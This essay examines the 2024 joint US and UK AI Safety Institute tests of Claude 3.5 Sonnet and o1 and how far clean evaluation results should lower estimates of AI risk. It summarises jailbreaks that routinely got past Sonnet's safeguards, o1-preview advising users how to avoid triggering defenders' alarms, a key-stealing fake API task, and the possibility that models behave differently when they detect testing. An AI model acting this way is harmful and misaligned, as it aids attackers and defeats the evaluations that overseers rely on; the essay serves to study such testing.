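# Whether government tests that find no dangerous capability change estimates of AI risk

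## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and what they found

In late 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), jointly conducted pre-deployment testing of two AI models. In this kind of testing, outsiders have a limited period to test a model before its public release. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The institutes published a technical report on each. On most of what they measured, the new model did about as well as models that were already publicly available.

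Government testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as expert hacking or help with biological weapons. A clean result is one that shows no dangerous capability, or none beyond those of models already public. Parts of what the institutes found were not clean. Whether readers should treat the two reports as clean results, and worry a little less about AI, depends first on what the institutes did and what they found.

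### The institutes and their access

US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. UK AISI was part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The latest name was still new when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared in October. The American office is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

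The institutes had access to the models because the companies agreed to give it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI on access to major new models, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda provide for access before and after release but are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported. Two years later, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

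A company that can decline testing can also choose what the testers see, so public test reports cover the models that companies were willing to hand over. This is a reason for caution about averages across many reports, but it matters less for Sonnet and o1 because each was its company's latest model at the time.

### Three different risk estimates

Arguments about test results easily go wrong when people mean different things by an "estimate of AI risk", which can have several meanings.

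A capability estimate covers one model and one harm, such as the probability that o1, with decent software around it, can carry out an intrusion that would otherwise take an expert. A release estimate is the probability that serious harm results from OpenAI putting o1 on the market. It depends on the model's capability, and also on how many people want to misuse o1, whether the safeguards stop them, how good the defenders are, and what the same people could have done with another model. A catastrophe estimate is the probability that AI of any kind causes a catastrophe within, say, the rest of the century, and much of it depends on models that nobody has built yet.

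The joint tests measured inputs to capability estimates. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI say that judging the size or probability of the risks requires considering a range of factors that their evaluation did not cover. Someone could therefore learn a good deal from the tests about whether Sonnet can hack, rather less about whether its release was dangerous, and perhaps very little about AI risk over the next thirty years.

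### How the institutes tested

The institutes examined Sonnet in four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined o1 in the first three. The two institutes ran separate tests, consulted each other on methods and interpretation, and gave their initial findings to the company before release.

They used four techniques on Sonnet, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes briefly:

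- **Question answering.** The model answers a set of questions on a topic, and usually another model grades the answers against a key.
- **Agent tasks.** The model works towards a goal in a virtual computer, with software tools, until it succeeds or runs out of steps.
- **Expert probing.** A specialist watches the model at work and looks more closely at where it fails.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers try to make the model comply with malicious requests that it would normally refuse.

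Both reports rely mostly on agent tasks, which ran in a simple loop. The testers' software sent the model the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of every step so far. The model replied with its next action, usually after some written reasoning. The software turned that reply into a command, ran it on an isolated machine, added the output to the record, and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model submitted an answer or used up its budget. The tools were ordinary: a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, a program that translates compiled software back into readable code.

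How well a model does in such a loop depends heavily on how the loop is set up. Drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, agent software and repeated attempts is called elicitation. Staff at both institutes first ran a separate "development set" of tasks, read through the results for faults that held the model back, and changed the prompts and environments before running the full tests. The o1 version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools, so they repaired its set-up twice and ran everything again.

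To have something to compare the scores with, the institutes gave the same tests to reference models, which are models already released. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024 (the older Sonnet), OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. They compared o1 with all of these and the upgraded Sonnet. In the first exercise, the institutes had tuned their agents to work well with the two Sonnets, which if anything would exaggerate the upgraded Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models. In a test for new dangers, it is better to overstate that lead than to understate it.

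Many of the scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. Pass@10 can be much higher than Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. For example, a model with an independent 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

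The margins of error in both reports are one standard error, which is the spread of the scores across tasks divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. They measure how much a score might have changed with a different set of similar tasks. US AISI and UK AISI note in the o1 report that the margins don't include how much it might have changed with a different agent design. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, and they warn in both reports that the scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

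The main scores were as follows. A margin appears wherever the institutes printed one.

| Test | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0 ± 8.0% | 35.0 ± 7.6% |
| Cybench hacking tasks, Pass@1 | 26.5 ± 6.6% | 25.8 ± 6.5% | 34.5 ± 7.1% | 29.8 ± 6.9% |
| UK hacking tasks, non-expert level, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
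| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57.3 ± 7.3% | 46.2 ± 5.3% | 47.7 ± 4.0% | 48.7 ± 6.9% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Hacking

US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions. In each challenge, the player must get past a target system's defences and retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. Every model made ten attempts at every task, and each attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had used 100 messages.

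Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%) at Pass@10 and the best reference model solved 14 (35%), so they performed about equally.

The o1 model solved 18 tasks (45%), while the best two reference models solved 14 each (35%). This ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference than the margins of about eight points on each score suggest, because those margins mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the set, and all the models faced the same tasks. o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Compared with either of the models that scored 35%, it solved four more tasks and failed none that the other model solved. If the models were equally good and each of those four disagreements were a coin toss, all four would favor o1 one time in sixteen. The strongest evidence comes from one of the cryptography challenges,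 which o1 solved in all ten attempts and every reference model failed in all ten. On the other two, o1 succeeded in three attempts and in one.

o1 had some additional skill in a narrow area. Cybench gives a rough scale of difficulty by recording how long the first human team needed for each challenge in competition. o1 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on each of the twelve challenges that a human team had solved within 20 minutes. The three newly solved challenges had taken humans 36, 42 and 65 minutes. Sixteen of the 40 challenges had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes, in one case nearly 25 hours, and no model in either exercise solved any of those sixteen. When US AISI halved the message budget, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than 1%, whereas o1 kept solving further challenges after the other models had levelled off.

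UK AISI had its own set of 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts inside and outside the institute had written the other 32 privately, partly so that the answers would not turn up in a model's training data. Reviewers rated each task on a scale of skill:

- **Level 1, technical non-expert:** someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security.
- **Level 2, apprentice:** one to three years of professional experience.
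- **Level 3, practitioner:** three to ten years.
- **Level 4, expert:** a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas.
- **Levels 5 and 6, nation state:** moderately resourced and well resourced.

Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, compared with 82% for the older Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. At apprentice level it solved 36% of 14 tasks, one more task than the older Sonnet (29%), while GPT-4o solved none. Sonnet improved most clearly at exploiting vulnerabilities at non-expert level, where it solved 82% of 17 tasks, up from 59% for the older Sonnet. On tasks that required planning and carrying out longer attacks, it did well at non-expert level but failed all eight harder tasks. UK AISI cautioned that it had not tested this area well enough to draw a firm conclusion.

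In the same exercise, o1 scored 79% at non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level, below Sonnet's 90% and 46%. The o1 report is inconsistent about the apprentice score. US AISI and UK AISI give it as 46% in the summary, equal to Sonnet's, but as 36% in the body, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, but it is odd too, since no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. It happens to match the score the report gives for vulnerability discovery tasks. The discrepancy matters little, because each of the 13 tasks is worth almost eight percentage points and the two figures therefore differ by only about one task.

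The expert probing of Sonnet is in some ways better evidence than the scores, because a model might fail an automated test only for lack of one small hint. UK AISI's testers took three tasks that Sonnet had failed and helped it by giving it information about the solution or correcting its course when it got stuck. The hardest task required the attacker to exploit three weaknesses. Sonnet consistently found two of them, but hints never got it through the third, which was cryptographic. On an apprentice-level task, it could not write a working attack even after the testers had supplied the right strategy and the outline of the code. On another, it mapped the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Help from a modestly skilled human partner would not have made these attempts succeed.

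The o1 report also includes a less reassuring finding about o1-preview. UK AISI found that the model could warn users when a technique it had recommended might set off a defender's alarms, and could advise them on how to avoid that. The institute thought o1 probably had the same ability, which none of the scores in the table measures.

The British tests hardly covered the upper part of the scale. Most of the tasks were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at level 3, only two were at level 4, and none were at levels 5 and 6. UK AISI explains that tasks at the nation-state levels are inherently hard to automate because they would have to imitate sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. The institute also ran no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or of knowledge about critical national infrastructure, and it barely tested the writing of malicious code.

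The gap at the top of the scale matters somewhat less than it first seems, because the models solved fewer than half of the apprentice tasks. A model that struggles with the work of a second-year professional is unlikely to be able to do the work of a state intelligence service. But a model that fails easier tasks can still solve harder ones. In the second exercise, Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task while failing more than half of the apprentice-level ones, and o1 failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts although it solved several that reviewers had rated harder. The three cryptography challenges also show that models can have isolated strengths, and a handful of tasks at the top cannot rule one out there.

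### Biology

The published biology results come only from US AISI, because UK AISI did not release its own. US AISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research: analyzing DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, reading figures, and reading tables. PhD-level experts had also answered LAB-Bench questions, so the models' results can be compared with a human baseline.

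Without tools, Sonnet scored significantly below the experts in every biology category except reading tables. The institute then gave the models a Python interpreter with standard bioinformatics packages for the sequence and cloning questions. With these, Sonnet scored above all the reference models and slightly above the human experts on the sequence questions. The tools made no clear difference on the cloning questions, where Sonnet stayed well below the experts.

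The result with tools is the fairer of the two because the human experts had tools too. US AISI and UK AISI point out that it is also closer to how people use such models. Sonnet did not change between the two runs. It went from below the experts to above them on the same questions because the testers had added some free software.

The same thing happened to o1 on a smaller scale. Tools brought it close to the experts on sequence questions. On cloning questions, tools helped only marginally when o1 answered each question once, but o1 matched the experts when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. The institute did not repeat this on the sequence questions because asking 600 questions 20 times each would have cost too much.

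US AISI had doubts about how much a multiple-choice test shows, so for o1 it rewrote five types of sequence question, 40 of each, to make the model produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the answer options had helped the model. But many of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as a fragment length of 380 where the key had 379, and a biologist could probably still use an answer that close.

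The questions covered ordinary research skills, some of which would be useful to someone working with dangerous organisms. They did not cover knowledge of biological weapons or help with plainly dangerous work, which US AISI and UK AISI list as subjects for further evaluations. No one carried out an uplift study, in which people try to complete real laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. US AISI concludes in the o1 report that it remains uncertain how the model's biological capabilities translate into real-world risks. Therefore, neither a score above the expert baseline on sequence questions nor a score below it on protocol questions is enough to establish whether a model has a dangerous capability.

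### Software and machine learning

The institutes give two reasons for including programming tests in a search for dangers. AI systems that speed up AI research make the field harder to oversee, and a model that is bad at hacking might still help someone build one that can hack well.

US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench in which an agent must improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% is the unimproved starting point, and 100% is the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points, compared with 46.2% for the older Sonnet. The report's summary gives 48% for the best reference model. With only nine tasks, US AISI found no statistically significant improvement. In the second exercise, o1 averaged 47.7%, while o1-preview and Sonnet each averaged about 49%. Sonnet's score had dropped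 by about nine points since the first report.

A developer who runs the agent ten times will keep the best system and discard the rest, so the average over attempts is not always the relevant number. o1 came first when only the best of ten attempts counted, with 81.0 ± 3.8% against 78.3 ± 5.4% for o1-preview, but that lead is well within the margins. The gap between o1's average of 48% and its best-attempt score of 81% on the same tasks is more notable.

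UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, more than half of them adapted from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The newer Sonnet scored 66% in software engineering, against 64% for the older version, and 47% in general reasoning, against 35% for GPT-4o and 29% for the older Sonnet. The o1 model scored 50% in software engineering, against 67% for the newer Sonnet, and matched o1-preview in reasoning. All the models scored close to zero in machine learning.

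Nearly all of these tasks would take an expert less than an hour. Of the four that would take longer, the longest was a six-hour task to remove duplicates from a large set of text, and no model succeeded at it. Another, which takes an expert about an hour, is closer to actual crime. The agent has to build an imitation of Anthropic's programming interface that steals the access keys of people who connect to it. In the second exercise, o1 succeeded in 30% of attempts and Sonnet in 60%, and o1-preview and the older Sonnet each succeeded at least once in ten tries. By the relative standard this is a clean result because older public models could do it too, even though the task produces a working tool for theft.

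### Sonnet's safeguards

The worst finding in either report concerns safeguards, the training and filters that lead a model to refuse malicious requests. Both institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around them. Most of the jailbreaks were public or lightly adapted from public ones, and UK AISI did not tune any of them to the new model.

When US AISI sent Sonnet harmful requests without any jailbreak, an automated grader gave 98% of the answers the lowest of five marks for helpfulness. With each of the four jailbreaks the agency tested, at least half of the answers received one of the two highest marks. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious questions. Attacks that had worked on the older Sonnet mostly worked on the new one too. NIST wrote that testers could routinely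 get around the safeguards, and that the same was true of other companies' systems.

This finding also has limits. Most of the grading measured whether the model complied and how complete its answer looked, and only some measured whether the help was good. In one set of harmful agent tasks where UK AISI scored the quality of the work, Sonnet did no better than its predecessor once both had complied. The institutes also tested the model with only its built-in defences, while a company can add others, such as account monitoring.

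Even so, the finding changes what the rest of the report can support. A model with a dangerous capability might still be fairly safe to release if it reliably refused to use it. Sonnet's refusals did not hold, so any reassurance about its release has to come from evidence that it could not do much harm even when it complied. That evidence comes almost entirely from the hacking and biology tests. The institutes published no safeguard tests of o1, and the version they had lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one.

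### What the institutes declined to conclude

The institutes reported the models' scores and compared them with those of other models and, in some cases, people. Neither report contains a finding that a model had no dangerous capability, because the institutes set no threshold above which a skill would count as dangerous.

In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI also warn that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They describe the findings as preliminary and the assessment as partial, made at a single point in time with methods still under development. They expect users to find ways of getting more out of the models than they did in their limited period of access. In the o1 report, they add that UK AISI could not assess the upper limit of the model's hacking ability in the time available.

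Some of the disclaimers are routine, such as the notice that the institutes endorse no commercial product. But in the statement about o1's ceiling, the institutes make a specific admission about their measurement of the very quantity that someone worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know.

"No dangerous capability" is therefore the reader's inference, and it requires two assumptions that the institutes did not supply. The first is that these tests would have revealed a dangerous capability if the model had one. That is plausible for hacking skills up to apprentice level, but the tests contained very little that could have revealed a capability for expert-level attacks or weapons-related biology. The second is that the reference models themselves posed a tolerable risk. The institutes offer some support for this, since GPT-4o and the older Sonnet had been on the market for months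 and could serve as a point of reference for real-world effects. But "no worse than what is already out there" only compares the new model with older ones, so any danger present in those models may also be present in the new one.

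## How far a clean test result should lower a probability

If Sonnet or o1 had a dangerous capability, the institutes' tests might or might not have revealed it. The more likely they were to reveal it, the more a clean result should lower a reader's estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relation.

### Bayes' rule and detection power

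The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence comes in:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a clean result, the two hypotheses are that the model has some capability and that it lacks it:

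likelihood ratio = P(clean result if the model has the capability) ÷ P(clean result if it lacks it)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio of 0.5 halves them, and a ratio of 0 would rule the capability out.

The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of that result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. The first probability depends on the test's detection power, which is the probability that the test reveals a capability if the model has it. A test with 90% detection power misses one capable model in ten, so the first probability is 0.1. If the test never gives a false alarm, the second probability is 1, and the likelihood ratio is one minus the detection power.

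Suppose two readers both think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain capability, and both see the same clean result from a test with no false alarms. The first believes the test detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it, and the second believes it detects only 20%. At their shared starting estimate, 100 out of 1,000 such models would have the capability. Under the first reader's assumption, the test catches 90 of those and misses 10. The other 900 models also get clean results, so 10 of the 910 clean models have the capability, and the reader's estimate falls to 1.1%. Under the second reader's assumption, the test catches 20 and misses 80, so the estimate falls to 80 in 980, or 8.2%. The second reader's estimate is now more than seven times the first's, although both started at 10% and agree on every number in the test report.

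The same calculation for other starting points gives the following.

| Detection power | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. If bear tracks around a cabin are more probable when a bear has visited than when none has, then a search that finds no tracks must lower the probability of a bear, though perhaps by very little. People often use the saying to dismiss clean results, as Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, did in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find banned weapons in Iraq.

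Stephens also describes when the saying holds. A lack of bear tracks around a cabin is not evidence against bears if a friend always covers the tracks up, or if nobody looked for them. The published joint tests contained no questions about biological weapons, so their likelihood ratio on that subject is close to 1, except to the extent that a model's general laboratory skill is evidence about it.

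A reader can also work out beforehand how each possible result would change the estimate. The reader who trusts the test sees a 9% chance of an alarm, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 91% chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 1.1%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 10%, the starting estimate. Bayes' rule always gives this average, so a likely small fall in the estimate has to be balanced by an unlikely but larger rise. Someone who thinks the test could not have raised an alarm therefore has no grounds for feeling reassured by a clean result.

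### Few tasks, and tasks that fail together

Suppose a model tries three independent tasks of some dangerous kind and fails all three. If its true success rate on such tasks were 63%, it would have a 37% chance of failing each one and about a 5% chance (0.37³) of failing all three. A higher success rate would make three failures even less likely. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 63%.

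For *n* independent failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It is 63% after three failures, 26% after ten and 9.5% after thirty. The limit is the highest rate consistent with the data at that confidence level, so 63% is not a best guess. A reader who had considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would expect a rate of 20% after three failures, and would be 95% sure that it was below 53%.

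The usual error bars don't show this uncertainty when a model fails every task, because they are calculated from variation in the scores and there is none. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula then gives an interval of zero width, as if the testers knew the success rate exactly. In their simulations, the standard 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend other intervals that are just as easy to compute. In the joint tests, Sonnet failed all eight of UK AISI's harder tasks on planning and carrying out longer attacks, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

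All of these limits assume that the tasks are independent, and they rarely are. Three hacking tasks may all need the same faulty tool, or the model may refuse all three for the same reason. If one common cause decides all three results, the testers have in effect run one trial, and the limit rises from 63% to 95%. If the tasks are equally likely to share one outcome or to be independent, the limit is 90%.

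Larger tests have the same problem because their questions often come in families, such as several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for such families could make the standard error more than three times as large. A common correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 questions per family and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

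Real attacks also take several steps, and an attacker may not have to start again after each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a 2024 test in which researchers divided a task into four steps and ran Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each step from a prepared starting position. The models failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single steps an agent could make in the real world while these results still showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The agent could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps each step it has completed.

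Even those figures assume that no hidden common cause makes some campaigns easy and others hopeless. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two steps 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes both on the first try 1% of the time. If the same circumstances decide both steps, it completes both 10% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore make an attack look much harder than it is.

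### What a clean benchmark can establish

Some dangers appear so rarely that even hundreds of clean answers may be only weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this limit with an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. The test itself sets this ceiling, so rescoring or regrouping the answers afterwards cannot raise it.

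Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the share of prompts that draw out a harmful answer. Under the worse hypothesis the rate is *p*, and under the better one it is some fraction *r* of *p*. For *n* independent prompts with no harmful answer:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, 520 clean answers give a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower. A reader who began with a 10% probability for the higher rate would lower it to 7.9%. The evidence is weak because a model with the higher rate would still give 520 clean answers 59% of the time.

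The results depend heavily on the harm rate. In the table below, the better hypothesis is always half the worse one.

| Worse harm rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | A 10% estimate becomes | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.8% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 9.8% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
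| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 10.0% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is good evidence against common harms. For rare harms, the number of prompts required grows in proportion to the rarity, until the test becomes infeasible. If τ is the factor by which the odds must shrink and *N* is the largest feasible number of prompts, Kaur puts the boundary at a harm rate of about −ln τ ÷ [*N*(1 − *r*)]. With 100,000 prompts and a requirement only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no feasible benchmark of this kind can certify that a model is safe. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

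How small τ should be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Someone starting from even odds would need them to fall by a factor of 100. The reader who went from 10% to 1.1% after a clean result on a test with 90% detection power ended at odds of 1 to 90, slightly too high for release.

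Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. At this rate, both results are evidence of safety. A model with the worse rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 and a model with the better rate between two and three, so seeing only one favors the better rate, and seeing none favors it more strongly. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when the worse rate is below about 1 in 375. From there down to about 1 in 750, a clean result is still stronger evidence. For rarer harms, the single harmful answer is stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.7 at 1 in 1,000 and about 26 at 1 in 10,000.

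### Harm rates and capabilities

A harm rate is a natural way to describe safeguards. A model that refuses most malicious requests but answers a few has a failure rate, which testers can estimate by sending many requests. A rate also describes some capabilities well. If a model can break into a system once in a thousand tries, and an attacker can keep trying safely and at little expense, then the model has a dangerous capability, and ten failed attempts are almost no evidence against it.

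Treating each task as another draw from the same urn works less well when the question is whether a model can do something at all. Hacking tasks differ in difficulty, so failure on easy ones makes success on hard ones less likely, and the urn approach ignores this. It can also make the evidence look too strong, since a thousand easy tasks would reveal little about a skill that none of them requires.

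Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output under any method of elicitation. For that question, one reproduced success is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20 if the procedure has a 5% chance of a false positive. Kaur gives a clean result a ratio of about 1, however many prompts the testers used. That is right if even a capable model would almost never show the ability during the test, but too pessimistic if it usually would.

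The same work gives a more general formula that covers both cases. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a testing procedure gets the harmful behavior out of a model that has the dangerous trait (the test's detection power), and *q*₀ the probability that it does so with a model that lacks the trait (its false-alarm rate). After *n* independent runs without success, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. With one run and no false alarms, this is the calculation that separated the two readers at 10%.

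By this formula, a good procedure provides far more evidence than a long list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, if an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones fails, that failure carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones barely distinguishes them, and five such failures provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the better campaign. This is a reason to give weight to UK AISI's expert probing of Sonnet, in which the model failed to complete three attacks even with hints. It is not a reason to count each hint as a new trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one campaign.

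The formula requires a value for detection power, which testers rarely measure. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and see how often the test finds it. The joint tests detected the easier hacking skills, but none of the reference models came near expert level, so any figure for the tests' power to detect expert-level hacking is a judgement. A positive control can also mislead if the new model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. A clean result on one kind of prompt or task sets no limit on harm from a different kind unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

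### From one model to the long-run estimate

A clean test result lowers the estimated probability that the tested model has a dangerous capability. It lowers the estimated probability of a catastrophe from any AI much less, because only part of that risk depends on the tested model.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%, and one percentage point of that comes from a particular model. That point might be a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, multiplied by a 10% chance that the capability would lead to catastrophe. The other 19 points come from other systems, most of which don't exist yet. If a perfect test finds nothing, the estimate falls to 19%. If the test would detect the capability only 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 19.1%, and if only 20% of the time, to 19.8%. Two readers who disagree about which of these detection rates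 is right would differ by a factor of about seven on the chance that the model has the capability, but by less than one percentage point on the chance of catastrophe.

This arithmetic holds the other 19 points fixed. They could also change if the result were evidence about later models, for instance that dangerous skills will arrive more slowly than people had feared. But the change is small when almost everybody expected the result. Suppose a clean result had a 95% chance if catastrophe is avoided and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, and a 20% probability of catastrophe falls to 19.1%. To justify a much larger drop, a reader would have to think that if catastrophe were coming, this model would probably have shown a dangerous capability already. Few people who worried about AI in 2024 thought that about o1.

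### Why careful readers can go on disagreeing

More testing would eventually settle the argument if each new test had some independent chance of detecting the capability. As clean results accumulated, both readers' estimates would fall toward zero, though at different speeds. But if a reader suspects that the tests cannot detect the capability at all, further clean results may not bring that reader's estimate to zero.

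Suppose two readers each give a 50% chance that a kind of test is blind to some capability, and a 50% chance that each run detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present. One starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable, the other with 80%. An endless series of clean results would rule out a capable model with a working test, but not a capable model with a blind one. Each reader's odds that the model is capable would therefore fall to half their starting value and no further. The first reader would end at 5.3% and the second at 67%, and more runs of the same test would not bring their estimates together. They would need a different kind of test, or a positive control that shows whether this one works.

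*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies a subtler version of this problem. It starts from the classic result that two people who see the same endless stream of evidence, and know how to read it, will end up agreeing. It then adds a very small doubt about how to read the evidence. In the paper's example, each person is almost sure how often the signals point to the truth, but allows a tiny chance that the signals carry no information. The two people's estimates of how often the signals are right differ slightly, perhaps 70% for one and 75% for the other.

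If the signals favor one answer 70% of the time, the first person becomes confident of that answer. The second expected 75%, and 70% over such a long series is so surprising that this person concludes the signals are probably worthless, a possibility they had given only a tiny chance, and returns to their original estimate. If the two began at one-third and two-thirds, they remain at least one-third apart forever. At the outset, each was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

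The result depends on how much probability people leave for surprising frequencies, and it fails when that probability shrinks very quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together for a long stretch before they separate again. The theorem concerns an endless series of results, and the joint tests produced only two reports on two models, so ordinary disagreement about detection power explains more of the dispute over those tests than the theorem does. A related point applies to shorter series. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites, they suspect a weapons program, but if they find it everywhere in a country, they start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, a long run of clean results from ever stronger models could make a reader suspect the tests.

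People can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence without reasoning badly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One believes that Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes that Smith has black and concludes that Jones is. Two doctors can also draw opposite conclusions from a cholesterol result if its meaning depends on the patient's blood sugar and they have different hunches about the blood sugar level. This can happen when a third factor affects the evidence other than through the disputed hypothesis. Without such a factor, people who differ only in their starting estimates must move in the same direction.

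Jern and colleagues apply this idea to a 1991 experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents surer that it was dangerous. Both reactions make sense if supporters judge a plant by whether its faults are contained and opponents judge it by whether faults occur at all. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this explanation, not that participants reasoned this way. When they assigned random probabilities to the simple structures that allow such divergence, it occurred in about 5% to 12% of trials.

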